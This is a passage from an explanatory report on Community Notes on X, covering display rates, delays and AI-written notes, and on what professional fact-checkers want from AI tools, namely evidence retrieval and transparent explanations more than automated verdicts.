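Most posts with a proposed note never get a displayed one; in the data from Slaughter and colleagues, only 16.9% did. If all the posts had spread equally, an 11.6% reduction in reposts on 16.9% of them would lower total reposts by about 2%. The real figure is probably somewhat higher, because posts with displayed notes tend to spread further. Such a small effect may help explain why *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) found no significant drop in total reposts or likes on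 misleading posts after X expanded the programme.

Notes also lead some authors to delete their posts. Chuai and colleagues estimate that a displayed note roughly doubles the odds of deletion.

The delays have continued, although estimates vary with the method. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that the first helpful note appeared after a median of 15.3 hours. The mean was 65.7 hours because a few notes took much longer. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports an average delay of 26 hours and finds that X displays 9% of notes.

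AI can write notes quickly, but it first has to receive the post. Miller and colleagues report that the median post in the largest feed for AI writers was already about three hours old. Volunteers then have to rate the note. Laprevotte examined 529,847 undisplayed notes that met X's other main requirements but scored too low. About a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. He proposes displaying a note once its ratings are stronger than those of several notes that X has already displayed. In a test on past data, this rule would have added 35,945 notes, but for notes that X also displayed, it was faster by a median of only 0.9 hours.

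### Why fact-checkers want help with evidence more than verdicts

Professional fact-checkers could use AI before publishing, which would give them a chance to catch its mistakes. *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (2021) summarises interviews by Full Fact with fact-checkers from 24 organisations in 50 countries. The fact-checkers wanted help monitoring harmful content, choosing claims, handling readers' tips, and writing and distributing articles. According to the paper, they also need tools that find earlier fact-checks and relevant evidence. Most interviewees did not expect to use automated verdicts in the foreseeable future. The interviews predate ChatGPT, so their expectations may have changed.

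Warren and colleagues found similar preferences in mid-2024, when they interviewed 10 fact-checkers from five continents for about an hour each. Six of the 10 used software to find claims on social media or in live debates. They could tolerate mistakes at this stage because a bad suggestion wastes only a little time. A wrong verdict is much more serious because the organisation may publish it.

Fact-checkers do much of their work finding evidence, and they are particular about sources. They want court records, official statistics, original videos or the person who first made the claim. One interviewee avoided citing news articles because they add interpretation. A system that relies on Wikipedia or news reports may therefore reach the right verdict without finding anything a fact-checker would cite. When evidence is missing, fact-checkers often contact an official or an academic, so a useful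 tool would identify the evidence it could not find.

Six interviewees described bad experiences using chatbots to find evidence. Some still found them useful for other tasks. One had built custom versions of ChatGPT to answer questions about long documents, and others used chatbots to edit or summarise their articles.

The interviewees doubted that software could give reliable verdicts, because many claims are partly true or depend on cultural and political context. One organisation in Poland publishes an article only after the whole team agrees. Warren and colleagues also cite an earlier test in which journalists found only 59% of a tool's classifications correct and only 58% of its evidence relevant.

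The interviewees also had clear requirements for any explanation a tool provides:

| What fact-checkers discussed | Interviewees, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| How the tool carried out the check | 9 |
| Enough detail for someone else to repeat it | 9 |
| Evidence they can verify themselves | 9 |
| Why the tool is uncertain | 8 |
| Whether the explanation reflects how the tool really reached its answer | 3 |

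A confidence score alone did not help fact-checkers much. One asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" Another wanted to know the reason for a tool's uncertainty, such as a key report being written by a scientist with several retracted papers. One tool offered a 20-page academic paper about deep learning, but fact-checkers wanted an explanation in familiar terms, including which sources the tool searched, which keywords it used and how it narrowed the results.

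This kind of record would be especially useful for multi-hop claims. In the Eddie George example, it would let a fact-checker see immediately if the system had looked up the wrong university.

Ten interviews are too few to show how common these views are, and all were in English. But the participants worked in very different conditions, and some of their problems had little to do with accuracy. Five said many tools worked poorly in languages other than English or with non-Western accents. Four mentioned cost, and some preferred free tools because readers could use them to repeat the check.

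Cost may have become a bigger obstacle since then. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey of 141 organisations, 45.3% said their revenue fell in 2025 and 67.2% described their finances as vulnerable. *Fact-Checkers Navigating Generative AI* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026) reports that organisations are nevertheless using generative AI more for verification, despite concerns about its accuracy, fairness and transparency.
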